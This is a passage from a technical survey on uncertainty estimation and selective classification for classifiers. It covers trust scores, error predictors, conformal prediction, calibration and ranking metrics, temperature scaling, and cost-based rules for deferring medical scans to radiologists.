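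$$\text{trust score} = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}}$$

Suppose a new scan is at a distance of 4 from the nearest normal scan, 2 from the nearest benign one and 10 from the nearest malignant one. If the classifier predicts "normal", the score is 2/4 = 0.5, a warning that another class is closer. If it predicts "benign", the score is 4/2 = 2. The method doesn't require retraining the classifier, but it does require storing the training examples and searching them for every new case.

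Jiang and colleagues proved that, with enough data and under assumptions about the shape of the classes, a high score means that the classifier probably gives the same answer as the best possible classifier, and a low score means that it probably doesn't. An answer with a high score can still be wrong, because even the best possible classifier is often wrong about ambiguous scans.

In experiments on five small benchmark datasets with three types of classifier, the trust score consistently identified right and wrong answers better than the classifier's own confidence. The advantage shrank as the researchers trained a network to higher accuracy. On photographs and images of digits, the score gave little or no improvement, and the result for CIFAR-100 was essentially negative. For images, they measured distances between features from the network's late layers, so the explanation in *A Canary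 in the Neural Mine*, that the last layer had already used most of that information, may apply here too. Distance is more useful for data such as a table of a dozen blood-test results, where it compares patients on quantities that are meaningful in themselves.

### Training a second model to predict errors

A more direct approach is to train a second model to predict the classifier's mistakes. The developer runs the classifier on labelled cases, marks each answer right or wrong, and trains the second model to predict these marks. Its output on a new case estimates the probability that the classifier is wrong. The labelled cases should be held out from the classifier's training, since a network that gets 9,990 of its 10,000 training scans right leaves the second model only ten mistakes to learn from.

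The second model can take the input itself or just the classifier's output. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) uses the classifier's full list of class probabilities to flag likely errors. A third model, trained only on the classifier's errors, then sorts the flagged cases by type. An error counts as human-like if it confuses two classes from the same broad category, such as two breeds of dog, but not if the classes come from different categories, such as a dog and a lorry. The third model learned from errors on the training set, where a network's probabilities are usually more confident than on new images, so the patterns it found may not fully carry over.

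A second model can improve on a classifier's confidence, even when that confidence is accurate overall, by using information the classifier missed. Suppose a classifier has 80% confidence on each of 200 scans, half from an old machine and half from a new one. It gets 70 of the old machine's scans right and 90 of the new one's, so its overall accuracy is also 80%. A second model that can distinguish the machines could estimate a 30% chance of error for the old machine's scans and 10% for the new one's.

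*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) presents a theorem by Aravind Gollakota and colleagues showing that a second model can do much better than the classifier's own estimate only if the classifier's percentages are off for some group of cases that the second model can identify. If the percentages are right within every such group, a property called multicalibration, a second model cannot improve much on them. Whether the second model can identify a group depends on its input. If it receives only the classifier's percentages, and these look the same for both machines, it cannot tell the machines apart.

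### Predicting the loss or plugging in probabilities

Developers can also estimate the expected loss, and not just the chance of error, either directly or indirectly. To estimate it directly, they record the classifier's loss on each labelled case and train a model to predict it by ordinary regression. To estimate it indirectly, they train a model to estimate the class probabilities and put these into the formula for conditional risk, as in the calculation that gave 2.24 for the example scan.

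Vasilyev and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10. They estimated the losses of a simple image network, whose average loss was 1.30, using models that included EfficientNet, a much stronger network:

| How they estimated the simple network's loss | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Plugging in EfficientNet's probabilities | 0.28 |
| Plugging in the simple network's own probabilities | 0.96 |
| Regression on features from a trained classifier | 1.09 |
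| Plugging in EfficientNet's probabilities after rescaling them | 1.71 |
| Regression with a simple network trained from scratch | 2.36 |
| Regression with an EfficientNet trained from scratch | 2.77 |

Plugging in probabilities did best. A reasonable explanation is that the loss is harder to learn because it depends on both the image and the classifier's quirks, while the probabilities depend only on the image. Vasilyev and colleagues prove a version of this for classes that a perfect classifier could separate without error.

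The size of the advantage is less convincing. The 0.28 comes from using a strong network to judge a weak one, and a developer who had the strong network would probably use it to classify the images instead. When the estimate came from the simple network's own probabilities, the advantage over the best regression was small (0.96 against 1.09). For a stronger classifier, a ResNet, the best plug-in estimate had a squared error of 1.40 and the best regression 1.83, but another plug-in estimate, at 1.92, was worse than all three regressions. An average loss of 1.30 is also too high to be an error rate, so these figures measure how well the methods predict the size of a loss, which may not carry over to the probability of a mistake.

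Rescaling EfficientNet's probabilities to improve their calibration made the estimates much worse. Vasilyev and colleagues suggest this is because such corrections fix the average over a group but can distort individual cases.

They also used the estimates to decide which images to pass to an expert at a fixed cost. A more accurate estimate was not always more useful for this. The ResNet classifier's own probabilities predicted its loss better than EfficientNet's did (an error of 0.48 against 0.62). But at a cost of 0.2 per image passed on, decisions based on EfficientNet's probabilities gave a lower total loss, 0.13 against 0.22. This is probably because a network gives a high probability to its own confident mistakes, so its estimated loss is low on the images an expert most needs to see, whereas a separately trained network may give the mistaken answer a low probability. At a cost of 2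 per image, ResNet's own probabilities gave a slightly lower total loss.

### Sets of classes with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, takes a different approach. Instead of attaching a number to one answer, it returns a prediction set, a list of classes that contains the true one with a chosen average frequency. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained classifier. For a 10% error target it goes like this:

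1. Set aside 99 labelled scans that played no part in training.
2. Give each one a score equal to 1 minus the share that the classifier gave to the correct class. If a scan was benign and "benign" got 30%, the score is 0.70.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. For $n$ calibration cases and an error target of $\alpha$, the position is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, which here is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
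4. For a new scan, keep every class whose score would be no higher than that.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.80, the set includes every class with a share of at least 0.20. A scan with shares of 0.55 for normal, 0.30 for benign and 0.15 for malignant gets a set of two classes, normal and benign. Shares of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 would give one class, and 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31 would give all three.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new scan and the 99 calibration scans are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely, then the new scan's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the true class whenever that score is among the 90 smallest, which happens at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or its percentages are wrong, although a poor classifier produces larger sets. But the data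 must be exchangeable, so distribution shift can break the guarantee.

The 90% is also an average over cases. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 new scans are easy, and their sets contain the true class 95% of the time, while the other 100 are difficult, and their sets contain it only 45% of the time. Then 855 + 45 = 900 sets contain the true class, which is 90% overall, even though more than half of the sets for difficult scans miss it. For the same reason, a set with a single class is not necessarily 90% likely to be right. No method can guarantee 90% for every individual case without further assumptions.

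Hofman and colleagues measured this gap using microscope images of mouse bone, sorted into three classes, with about 15 expert labels for each image. The sets from the algorithm above contained the true class 90% of the time and averaged 1.46 classes. But only 74% of the images had sets whose classes together received at least 90% of the experts' votes. Another version, which adds classes from the most to the least likely until their total share reaches a threshold, raised this to 79%, but its sets were larger, averaging 1.82 classes.

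### How the methods compare

The *probly* benchmark is the broadest recent comparison of methods that produce an uncertainty score. For its main image tests, Hofman and colleagues applied about two dozen methods to a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and averaged the results over three runs.

One test was selective classification, which ranks the test images by each method's total uncertainty, discards a growing share of the most uncertain ones, and averages the accuracy on the rest over all the shares. The other test used each method's epistemic score to detect images that belong to none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. "Near" images show things that resemble the known classes, and "far" images include textures and wild plants and animals. The result is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher epistemic score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance.

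| Method | Selective classification | Unfamiliar images, near | Unfamiliar images, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Deep ensemble (10 networks) | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper (same 10 networks) | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Bayesian network (100 samples) | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Monte Carlo dropout (100 passes) | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.912 | 0.751 | 0.761 |
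| Sub-ensemble | 0.902 | 0.681 | 0.733 |
| Evidential network | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Posterior network | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 |

An ensemble of ten networks scores less than one percentage point higher than a single network at selective classification. Some of that gain may come from more accurate predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates, since averaging usually improves accuracy and the score rewards accuracy as well as ranking. The gain is probably small because many errors on familiar kinds of image are confusions between known classes. In those cases, the single network's softmax probabilities are already split between the candidate classes, so the other networks add little.

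Softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, even when an unfamiliar image fits none of them. Separately trained networks can extrapolate differently on such images, and their disagreement raises the epistemic score. It helps to measure how much their probabilities differ, not only whether their top classes do. When Hofman and colleagues switched to an epistemic measure that is zero whenever all the members favour the same class, the deep ensemble's score on textures fell from 0.825 to 0.762, and BatchEnsemble's fell from 0.752 to 0.533. The credal wrapper in the table uses the same ten networks as the deep ensemble but detects unfamiliar images better, because it records the lowest and highest probability that any of them gives to each class.

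On near images, though, the deep ensemble hardly improved on the single network. This may be partly because the benchmark's ten ImageNet networks all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through randomness in further training, so they were probably more alike than ten networks trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, where the networks started from scratch, the ensemble had a larger advantage on near images, scoring 0.901 against the single network's 0.872.

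The low-compute ensembles did worse than the single network on all three measures, and 100 passes with dropout brought almost no benefit. The sub-ensemble did poorly partly because of how Hofman and colleagues measured its uncertainty. On ImageNet, switching from entropy to implied error probability cut a summary measure of its error rate from 9.80 to 7.52. Hofman and colleagues say this choice makes almost no difference to selective classification, which is true for most of the other methods.

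Evidential methods did worse than the single network on both tasks, and also on CIFAR-10. This fits the objection that labels do not show how much evidence a network should report. But the new training penalty also changes the classifier, so some of the gap in selective classification may come from less accurate answers. The posterior network may have scored near chance because the benchmark compressed each image into 16 numbers to represent 1,000 classes. Hofman and colleagues generally took their settings from the papers that introduced each method, and more tuning might improve some of the methods.

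A third test, active learning, complicates the case for separating out epistemic uncertainty. Choosing new training examples by total uncertainty usually worked at least as well as choosing them by epistemic uncertainty, unlike in the experiments by Bickford Smith and colleagues. On one artificial dataset, an ensemble reached an average accuracy of 0.783 when it chose examples by epistemic uncertainty and 0.857 when it chose them by total uncertainty. A single network that chose examples at random reached 0.875. Hofman and colleagues note that the problem may be poor estimates of epistemic uncertainty rather than the idea of using it.

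The benchmark paper recommends deep ensembles for a developer who needs one method for everything. Where computing is limited, it suggests deep deterministic uncertainty, which trains one slightly modified network and checks how typical an input's features are of the training data. That advice suits CIFAR-10, where the method beat the ordinary single network on every measure. On ImageNet, however, it scored only 0.681 on near images, well below the ordinary network's 0.777. The benchmark's results do not include SWAG, the trust score or separately trained error predictors, so they don't show how those would rank.

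## How can one tell whether an uncertainty estimate is good?

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions and seven are correct. If it gives all ten a confidence of 0.70, its confidence matches its accuracy, but the scores don't help find the three mistakes. If it instead gives 0.99 to each correct answer and 0.98 to each wrong one, a cut-off between the two values separates every mistake from the correct answers. But 0.98 is then misleading as a probability, because every answer that received it is wrong.

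Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and it is needed when a doctor will see the number. A classifier that always reports 0.70 is calibrated if it is right 70% of the time. Ranking is how well the scores place correct answers above wrong ones, and it is needed for choosing which scans to withhold. Scores of 0.99 for every correct answer and 0.98 for every wrong one rank the answers perfectly. Researchers often check only one of the two properties. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) points out that papers on calibration usually leave out selective classification, while papers on selective classification leave out whether the confidence values are numerically accurate.

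### Comparing confidence with accuracy

A single prediction is either right or wrong, so it can't show whether a confidence of 80% was correct. Tests of calibration therefore group predictions. A reliability diagram sorts the test cases into bins by confidence and plots the accuracy in each bin against the bin's average confidence. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) explains that the plot follows the diagonal for a perfectly calibrated classifier. An overconfident classifier's points fall below the diagonal.

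The expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin counted in proportion to the number of cases in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose the classifier that gets 900 of 1,000 scans right has an average confidence of 75% on its 200 least confident answers, and 130 of them (65%) are right. The other 800 have an average confidence of 98%, and 770 of them (96.25%) are right. With these two groups as the bins, the ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.0175 = 0.034. The larger gap between confidence and accuracy, 0.10, is the maximum calibration error, which Valdenegro-Toro suggests for applications where an average might hide a serious error.

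The measured error depends on the bins. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that opposite errors can cancel out if the bins are too wide. Suppose a classifier labels 100 scans with 72% confidence and gets 78 right, then labels another 100 with 78% confidence and gets 72 right. In a single bin, confidence and accuracy both average 75%, so the measured error is zero, although every stated probability is off by six points. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) stresses that, because the score is an average, a few wildly wrong predictions may barely change it.

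Very narrow bins have the opposite problem. Suppose a classifier assigns 70% confidence to each prediction and is right 70% of the time. If each bin holds one prediction, the accuracy in a bin is either 0 or 1, so the gap is 0.3 for seven predictions in ten and 0.7 for the other three. The ECE is then about 0.42, even though the classifier is perfectly calibrated. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that, without further assumptions, a binned estimate is reliable only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of test cases. It cites a proposal by Futami and Fujisawa to increase the number of bins with the cube root of the sample size, so eight times as many scans would allow twice as many bins.

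Bins are especially troublesome when the scores take only a few values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) asked GPT-5.2, a language model, to state its confidence in its answers to a multiple-choice exam from 0 to 100. Most of the scores were round numbers such as 90, 95 and 100. Using 20 bins instead of 10 changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value, even though the answers and scores were the same. A difference of a few per cent between two published ECEs may therefore mean very little.

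*V-ECE* (2026) avoids bins by training a second model to predict the true class from the classifier's output probabilities. For the absolute gap that ECE measures, the second model only needs to learn whether the true frequency is above or below the stated probability. Mistakes about the direction have little effect where the stated probability is nearly right.

### Penalties that reward honest probabilities

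Another way to avoid bins is to score each prediction separately. A scoring rule sets a penalty for a stated probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if stating the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty. The log loss used in training is proper, and so is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Here the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. (The multiclass version adds up the squared differences over all the classes.) If the true probability is $q$ and the classifier says $p$, the expected penalty is

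$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The term $(p-q)^2$ penalizes bad calibration and is zero when $p = q$. The term $q(1-q)$ remains even then, and it is small only when the classifier can separate predictions nearly sure to be right from those nearly sure to be wrong.

In the example of ten predictions, the constant 0.70 has a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, all of it from failing to separate right answers from wrong ones. The 0.99 and 0.98 scores have a Brier score of 0.288, all of it from bad calibration. The constant therefore has the better (lower) Brier score, even though it is useless for choosing cases. A classifier that gave 0.95 to the right answers and 0.10 to the wrong ones would have a Brier score of 0.005, far better than either.

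Proper scoring rules are a useful check on ECE because a classifier can't score well on them just by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every prediction. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) used two such rules, the Brier score and log loss, to check that its findings did not depend on the choice of ECE. But these rules measure calibration and ranking together, so a better Brier score could come from an improvement in either or both.

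### Temperature scaling

Developers can often repair bad calibration without retraining the network. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues applied to modern networks in 2017, divides all the logits by one number, the temperature $T$. The developer tries different values on the calibration set and keeps the one with the lowest log loss or ECE. A temperature above 1 makes the classifier less confident, and a temperature below 1 makes it more confident. For the scan with logits 2, 1 and 0.1, the classifier gives probabilities of 66%, 24% and 10% at the normal temperature of 1, and 50%, 30% and 19% at a temperature of 2. The largest logit stays the largest, so the answers and accuracy don't change.

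Temperature scaling can greatly reduce a classifier's expected calibration error (ECE). The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces the 2017 results for CIFAR-100, in which temperature scaling cut the ECE of an overconfident 110-layer ResNet from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of the older five-layer LeNet from 4.9% to 2.0%.

Temperature has a much smaller effect on how cases rank by confidence, and with two classes it has none. If the leading logit is ahead by $d$, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-d/T})$, so a case with a larger lead has a higher confidence at every temperature.

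With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change which of two cases has the higher confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, by Stephan Rabanser and Nicolas Papernot, gives an example. In case A, the top class's logit leads both rivals by 1. In case B, it leads one rival by 0.1 and the other by 3. At a temperature of 1, case A has the higher confidence, at 57.6% against 51.2%. At a temperature of 3, case B has the higher confidence, at 42.8% against 41.1%. The higher temperature raises the shares of classes that were well behind, and case A has two of those while case B has only one. Such swaps require a particular pattern of logits, so they usually make little difference. The paper cites other researchers who found that temperature scaling improved selective classification slightly, and one group who argued that calibration can make it worse.

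More flexible corrections can make the ranking of cases worse. Histogram binning replaces every score in a bin with that bin's accuracy, which improves calibration but leaves all the cases in the bin tied. In an August 2025 thesis, Rabanser listed binning methods and vector scaling, which adjusts each class's logit separately, as ways to improve ranking. Rabanser and Papernot reversed this advice in their later paper, citing experiments by Le-Coz and colleagues in which both methods consistently made it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones.

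### Measuring the ranking

The simplest measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) for error detection. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. AUROC does not depend on how many answers are wrong, so a classifier with 40% accuracy can have a higher AUROC than one with 95%.

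Selective classification depends on both accuracy and ranking. Lowering the threshold raises the classifier's coverage, the share of cases it answers, and usually raises its selective risk, the error rate among those cases. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. For the scan classifier, the selective risk is 10% at full coverage and 3.75% at 80% coverage, where the classifier makes 30 mistakes in 800 answers.

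The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, is the average selective risk over all coverages. To compute it, one sorts the answers from most to least confident, finds the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and averages these rates. With a perfect ranking of the ten predictions, the error rate is zero for the first seven steps and then 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10, so the AURC is 0.065. For tied scores, *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses the expected risk under a random order, so that the result doesn't depend on how the file is sorted.

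| Scores for the ten predictions | ECE (ten bins) | Brier score | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 for all | 0 | 0.210 | 0.5 | 0.300 |
| 0.99 if right, 0.98 if wrong | 0.287 | 0.288 | 1.0 | 0.065 |

An inaccurate classifier has a high AURC even with a perfect ranking. To judge the confidence score on its own, some researchers subtract the AURC that a perfect ranking of the same answers would have, which leaves the excess AURC. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules, then divides this excess by that of a random ranking, which gives a relative AURC of 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. On a large test set, a random ranking has an excess of $-a \ln a$ for a classifier with accuracy $a$, which is 0.095 at 90% accuracy and 0.35 at 50%. An excess of 0.09 is therefore almost as bad as random at 90% accuracy but fairly good at 50%.

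### Too much weight on a few confident mistakes

AURC is the most common summary of selective classification, but Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that it gives far too much weight to a few confident errors. If a classifier answers only its most confident case and gets it wrong, its selective risk is 100%. If it also answers the next case and gets it right, the risk is still 50%. The one error raises the risk curve at every coverage, and most where the classifier answers the fewest cases.

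When $n$ cases are ranked from most to least confident, an error in position $j$ adds $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=j}^{n}\frac{1}{k}$ to the AURC. Among 10,000 cases, an error in the top position counts about 14 times as much as one in the middle. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives the equivalent weight for unlimited data as $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of cases with lower confidence. This weight grows without limit as $G$ approaches 1.

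Traub and colleagues propose replacing the selective risk with a generalised risk, which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all cases instead of only the accepted ones. For the scan classifier at 80% coverage, the generalised risk is 30/1,000 = 3%, while the selective risk is 30/800 = 3.75%. Averaging the generalised risk over all coverages gives the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC. In the AUGRC, an error in the top position counts only about twice as much as one in the middle.

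A small example shows the difference. Ten answers include two errors, and the positions run from 1 for the most confident answer to 10 for the least:

| Positions of the two errors | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 0.5 | 0.303 | 0.110 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.5 | 0.149 | 0.110 |

Accuracy and AUROC are the same in both rows, but the AURC is twice as high in the top one. The AUGRC doesn't change because, for 0-1 loss, it depends only on the accuracy $a$ and the AUROC. On a large test set it is

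$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

At 90% accuracy, the AUGRC is 0.05 for random scores, 0.014 for an AUROC of 0.9 and 0.005 for a perfect ranking. Improving either the accuracy or the ranking while the other stays fixed always lowers the AUGRC, but it does not always lower the AURC.

Traub and colleagues found a real case of this on CIFAR-10. They compared a network trained with an option to decline (the Deep Gamblers method) with one that used the entropy from Monte Carlo dropout. Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and a better AUROC, but a worse AURC. It made 446 errors, but four of them, all among the 27% most confident answers, produced the peaks in its risk curve. The images behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or had the wrong label, so part of the AURC penalty may have come from correct answers to mislabelled pictures. Among the 13 confidence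 scores compared, Deep Gamblers ranked eighth by AURC and third by AUGRC, while the dropout score ranked fifth by AURC and seventh by AUGRC.

Switching from AURC to AUGRC also changed which three scores ranked highest on five of six datasets. The rankings were stable when Traub and colleagues resampled the test data 500 times, which suggests that the changes came from the measures rather than from chance.

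Selective risk is still useful when a hospital has already fixed its threshold. A patient whose scan the classifier has read wants to know the error rate among accepted scans, and Traub and colleagues recommend selective risk for that purpose. They object to averaging it over every threshold, including those where the classifier answers three cases out of 10,000. But AUGRC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use, and they suggest restricting the range where the irrelevant part is known. Small test sets are also a problem. The Pap smear study, which had only 917 images, cites work showing that AURC computed from limited data is biased and varies a lot, so it reports AURC separately for each split of the data.

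Neither measure accounts for how serious each mistake is unless the developer builds that in. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage even though one makes much more serious mistakes with high confidence. Any measure that depends only on the order of right and wrong answers has this weakness. This includes AUGRC in its usual form, although its definition allows other losses. For the scan reader, a missed cancer would need to count more than a false alarm.

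The usual test sets also contain only the known classes. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained the same network on CIFAR-100 in two ways. Standard training gave the better AURC on CIFAR-100, but training on images made from pieces of other images gave better detection of handwritten digits, which belong to none of the classes. They propose testing on both kinds of image together and counting every accepted digit as an error. The system can use one score to detect unfamiliar images and another to detect likely mistakes, each with its own threshold. Standard training did better on this combined measure.

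### The gap to a perfect ranking

A perfect ranking also gives a benchmark at each coverage, the highest accuracy the classifier could reach. Suppose the scan classifier has 90% accuracy, so it makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 scans. If it answers 95% of cases, it withholds 50 answers. If all 50 are mistakes, it gets 900 of the remaining 950 right, an accuracy of 94.7%. At 90% coverage or below, it could withhold all 100 mistakes and reach 100%. In general, a classifier with accuracy $a$ can reach at most $a/c$ at coverage $c$, or 100% if $c$ is no larger than $a$.

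Rabanser and Papernot (October 2025) call the shortfall from this benchmark the selective-classification gap. At 80% coverage, the scan classifier gets 96.25% right when 100% is possible, so its gap is 3.75 percentage points. The average gap over all coverages is the excess AURC. They bound the gap at each coverage by five terms:

$$\text{gap} \le \varepsilon_{\text{noise}} + \varepsilon_{\text{model}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{sample}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rest}}$$

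**Label noise** is the error that even the best possible classifier would make on the accepted cases. If every scan had an unavoidable 10% chance of error, accuracy would be 90% however the scans were ranked, while the benchmark at 80% coverage would still be 100%. Reaching the benchmark would require knowledge that nobody could have, so part of the gap cannot be closed.

**Model limits** are the extra errors that the classifier makes compared with the best possible one, for example because the network is too small.

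**Ranking error** is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases. In the earlier example of the two scanning machines, the classifier had 80% confidence on every scan but was right on 70% of the old machine's scans and 90% of the new one's. Because the scores are tied, answering half the scans gives an accuracy of about 80%. Answering only the new machine's scans would give 90%, so the ranking error is ten points.

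**Sampling error** comes from setting the threshold and measuring the accuracy on a limited number of cases. It shrinks with the square root of that number, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

**The remainder** is mostly imperfect training and distribution shift.

Each term suggests a remedy, such as repeated labelling for noise or a larger network for model limits. But the terms can't be read as shares of the gap that add up to 100%, because their sum is only an upper limit on the gap and the terms interact. For example, a larger network often ranks its answers better too.

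The two-class formula for model limits also contains a mistake. Suppose 10% of patients are ill, the scans contain no clue as to which, and a classifier calls everyone ill. It is right 10% of the time however it ranks the patients, so at 10% coverage the gap is 90 points. The published formula gives 10 points for noise and zero for both model limits and ranking, a total far below 90. The bound holds if $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is defined as the extra error compared with the best possible classifier, which is how Rabanser and Papernot describe it in words.

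### What narrows the gap

Rabanser and Papernot tested the effect of calibration on CIFAR-100 with three networks: a small one with two convolutional layers, a ResNet-18 and a larger WideResNet-50. They compared the plain top percentage with three alternatives. One was temperature scaling. Another was self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples as the network learns. The last was a deep ensemble of five networks. Rabanser's thesis gives the figures, with the gap averaged over all coverages:

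| Method | Small network: gap / ECE | ResNet-18: gap / ECE | WideResNet-50: gap / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top percentage | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed 94% of the calibration error but only about 1% of the gap. For the other two networks, it improved calibration only modestly and left the gap unchanged. This is strong evidence that calibration alone does little to improve selective classification. The result is also mathematically expected, because temperature scaling hardly changes the order of the answers.

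The ensemble reduced the gap by 16% to 24%. Rabanser and Papernot attribute this to better ranking, but some of the reduction may come from more accurate answers, since the gap also depends on accuracy. They attribute the much smaller gap of the larger networks to fewer model limits, but greater accuracy may explain part of that difference too.

Their results for language models show how much accuracy can matter. They ran two sizes of Gemma 3, Google's open model, on two multiple-choice tests: ARC-Challenge, which has school science questions, and MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. The larger model had a smaller gap on both. The relative gap in the last column is the average gap divided by $-a \ln a$, the gap that a random ranking would have at the same accuracy:

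| Model and test | Accuracy | Average gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 12B, ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 4B, MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.37 |

By this calculation, the larger model was no better at ranking its answers. Its gap was smaller because it made fewer mistakes, which still helps the user but does not give a developer a better confidence score.

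To study label noise, Rabanser and Papernot divided the MMLU questions into quarters by how much people and language models agreed on the answers. The smaller Gemma's gap was 0.018 on the quarter with the most agreement and 0.316 on the quarter with the least. A random ranking's average gap is at most 0.368 at any accuracy, so the model's gap on the most disputed questions was at least 86% of a random ranking's. Disagreement may also mean that a question is hard, so the experiment can't separate the effect of noisy labels from that of the model not knowing the answer. On photographs labelled by several people, the accuracy at each coverage also fell as the labellers disagreed more.

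Another experiment tested whether a second model could find mistakes that the confidence score had missed. The second model received the 512 features that a ResNet-18 computes for each image and learned from held-out examples to predict the network's errors. On CIFAR-10, it predicted errors only slightly better than the network's own confidence did as training went on. On CIFAR-100, it did much better than the network's confidence, with or without temperature scaling, but not much better than confidence from self-adaptive training or an ensemble. On photographs of 196 types of car, the ensemble was the only method whose confidence it improved on only slightly.

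Rabanser and Papernot treat the second model's advantage as a measure of ranking error, but it only partly measures that. They scored the second model by squared error, so it could also gain by correcting bad calibration, and temperature scaling had barely improved the ResNet-18's calibration on CIFAR-100. Their plot also shows how much the advantage changed after the first round of training, but not how large it was then. The experiment is still a practical check, because if the second model finds many extra mistakes, the developer learns that the current score leaves out useful information.

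Distribution shift also widened the average gap, from 0.004 on clean CIFAR-10 images to 0.106 on images with the most severe blur, noise and other corruptions. Lower accuracy on the corrupted images probably explains part of the increase. A developer who tested only clean images would not have seen this increase.

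## Which cases should be handed to a person?

A good ranking shows which scans a hospital should review first, but not how many to review. Chow's rule sets the cutoff using the costs of errors and reviews. Suppose an error costs the hospital 500 and a radiologist's review costs 20. If the classifier answers a scan with error probability $e$, the expected cost is $500e$. If a radiologist who never makes mistakes reviews the scan instead, the cost is 20. Review is cheaper when $500e > 20$, so the hospital should send the radiologist every scan with an error probability above 0.04. In general, the threshold is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. Here, even a scan that the classifier has a 95% chance of getting right should go to the radiologist, because an error costs 25 times as much as a review.

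Chow set out the rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which also shows how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rates alone. Lowering the threshold from 5% to 4% rejects the cases with error probabilities between those values, so 100 newly rejected cases should include four or five errors. Adding up the errors over such steps gives the error rate at any threshold without labelled cases, but only if the error probabilities are correct.

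Real reviewers make mistakes too. If the radiologist gets 3% of such scans wrong, deferral costs $20 + 0.03 \times 500 = 35$ on average, and the threshold rises to 35/500 = 0.07. With $h(x)$ for the probability that the person is wrong about case $x$, the rule is to defer when

$$e(x) > h(x) + \frac{\text{cost of a review}}{\text{cost of an error}}$$

If the radiologist gets 10% of these scans wrong, the threshold rises to 0.14. This calculation should use the radiologist's error rate on deferred scans, which may be well above their average because those scans tend to be difficult.

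If a missed disease costs more than a false alarm, the hospital needs two thresholds. Suppose a miss costs 500, a false alarm 50 and a review by a perfect radiologist 20. "Healthy" is then the cheapest answer when the probability of disease is below 4%, "diseased" is cheapest above 60%, and the radiologist should review everything in between. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) includes the reviewer's error rate in this kind of calculation. If the radiologist is wrong 3% of the time, whether or not the patient is ill, the range for review shrinks to between about 4.4% and 45%.

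They also derive the highest review cost at which deferral still saves money, which is the saving from avoided errors divided by the number of reviews. In the running example, reviewing the 200 least confident of 1,000 scans catches 70 errors. If each error costs 500, this saves 35,000, or 175 per review. If the radiologist gets six of the 200 wrong, the saving falls to 160 per review. When a review costs less than this, reviewing all 200 scans is better than reviewing none, but because the saving is an average, the last few reviews may still cost more than they save.

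### Thresholds for a budget or an error limit

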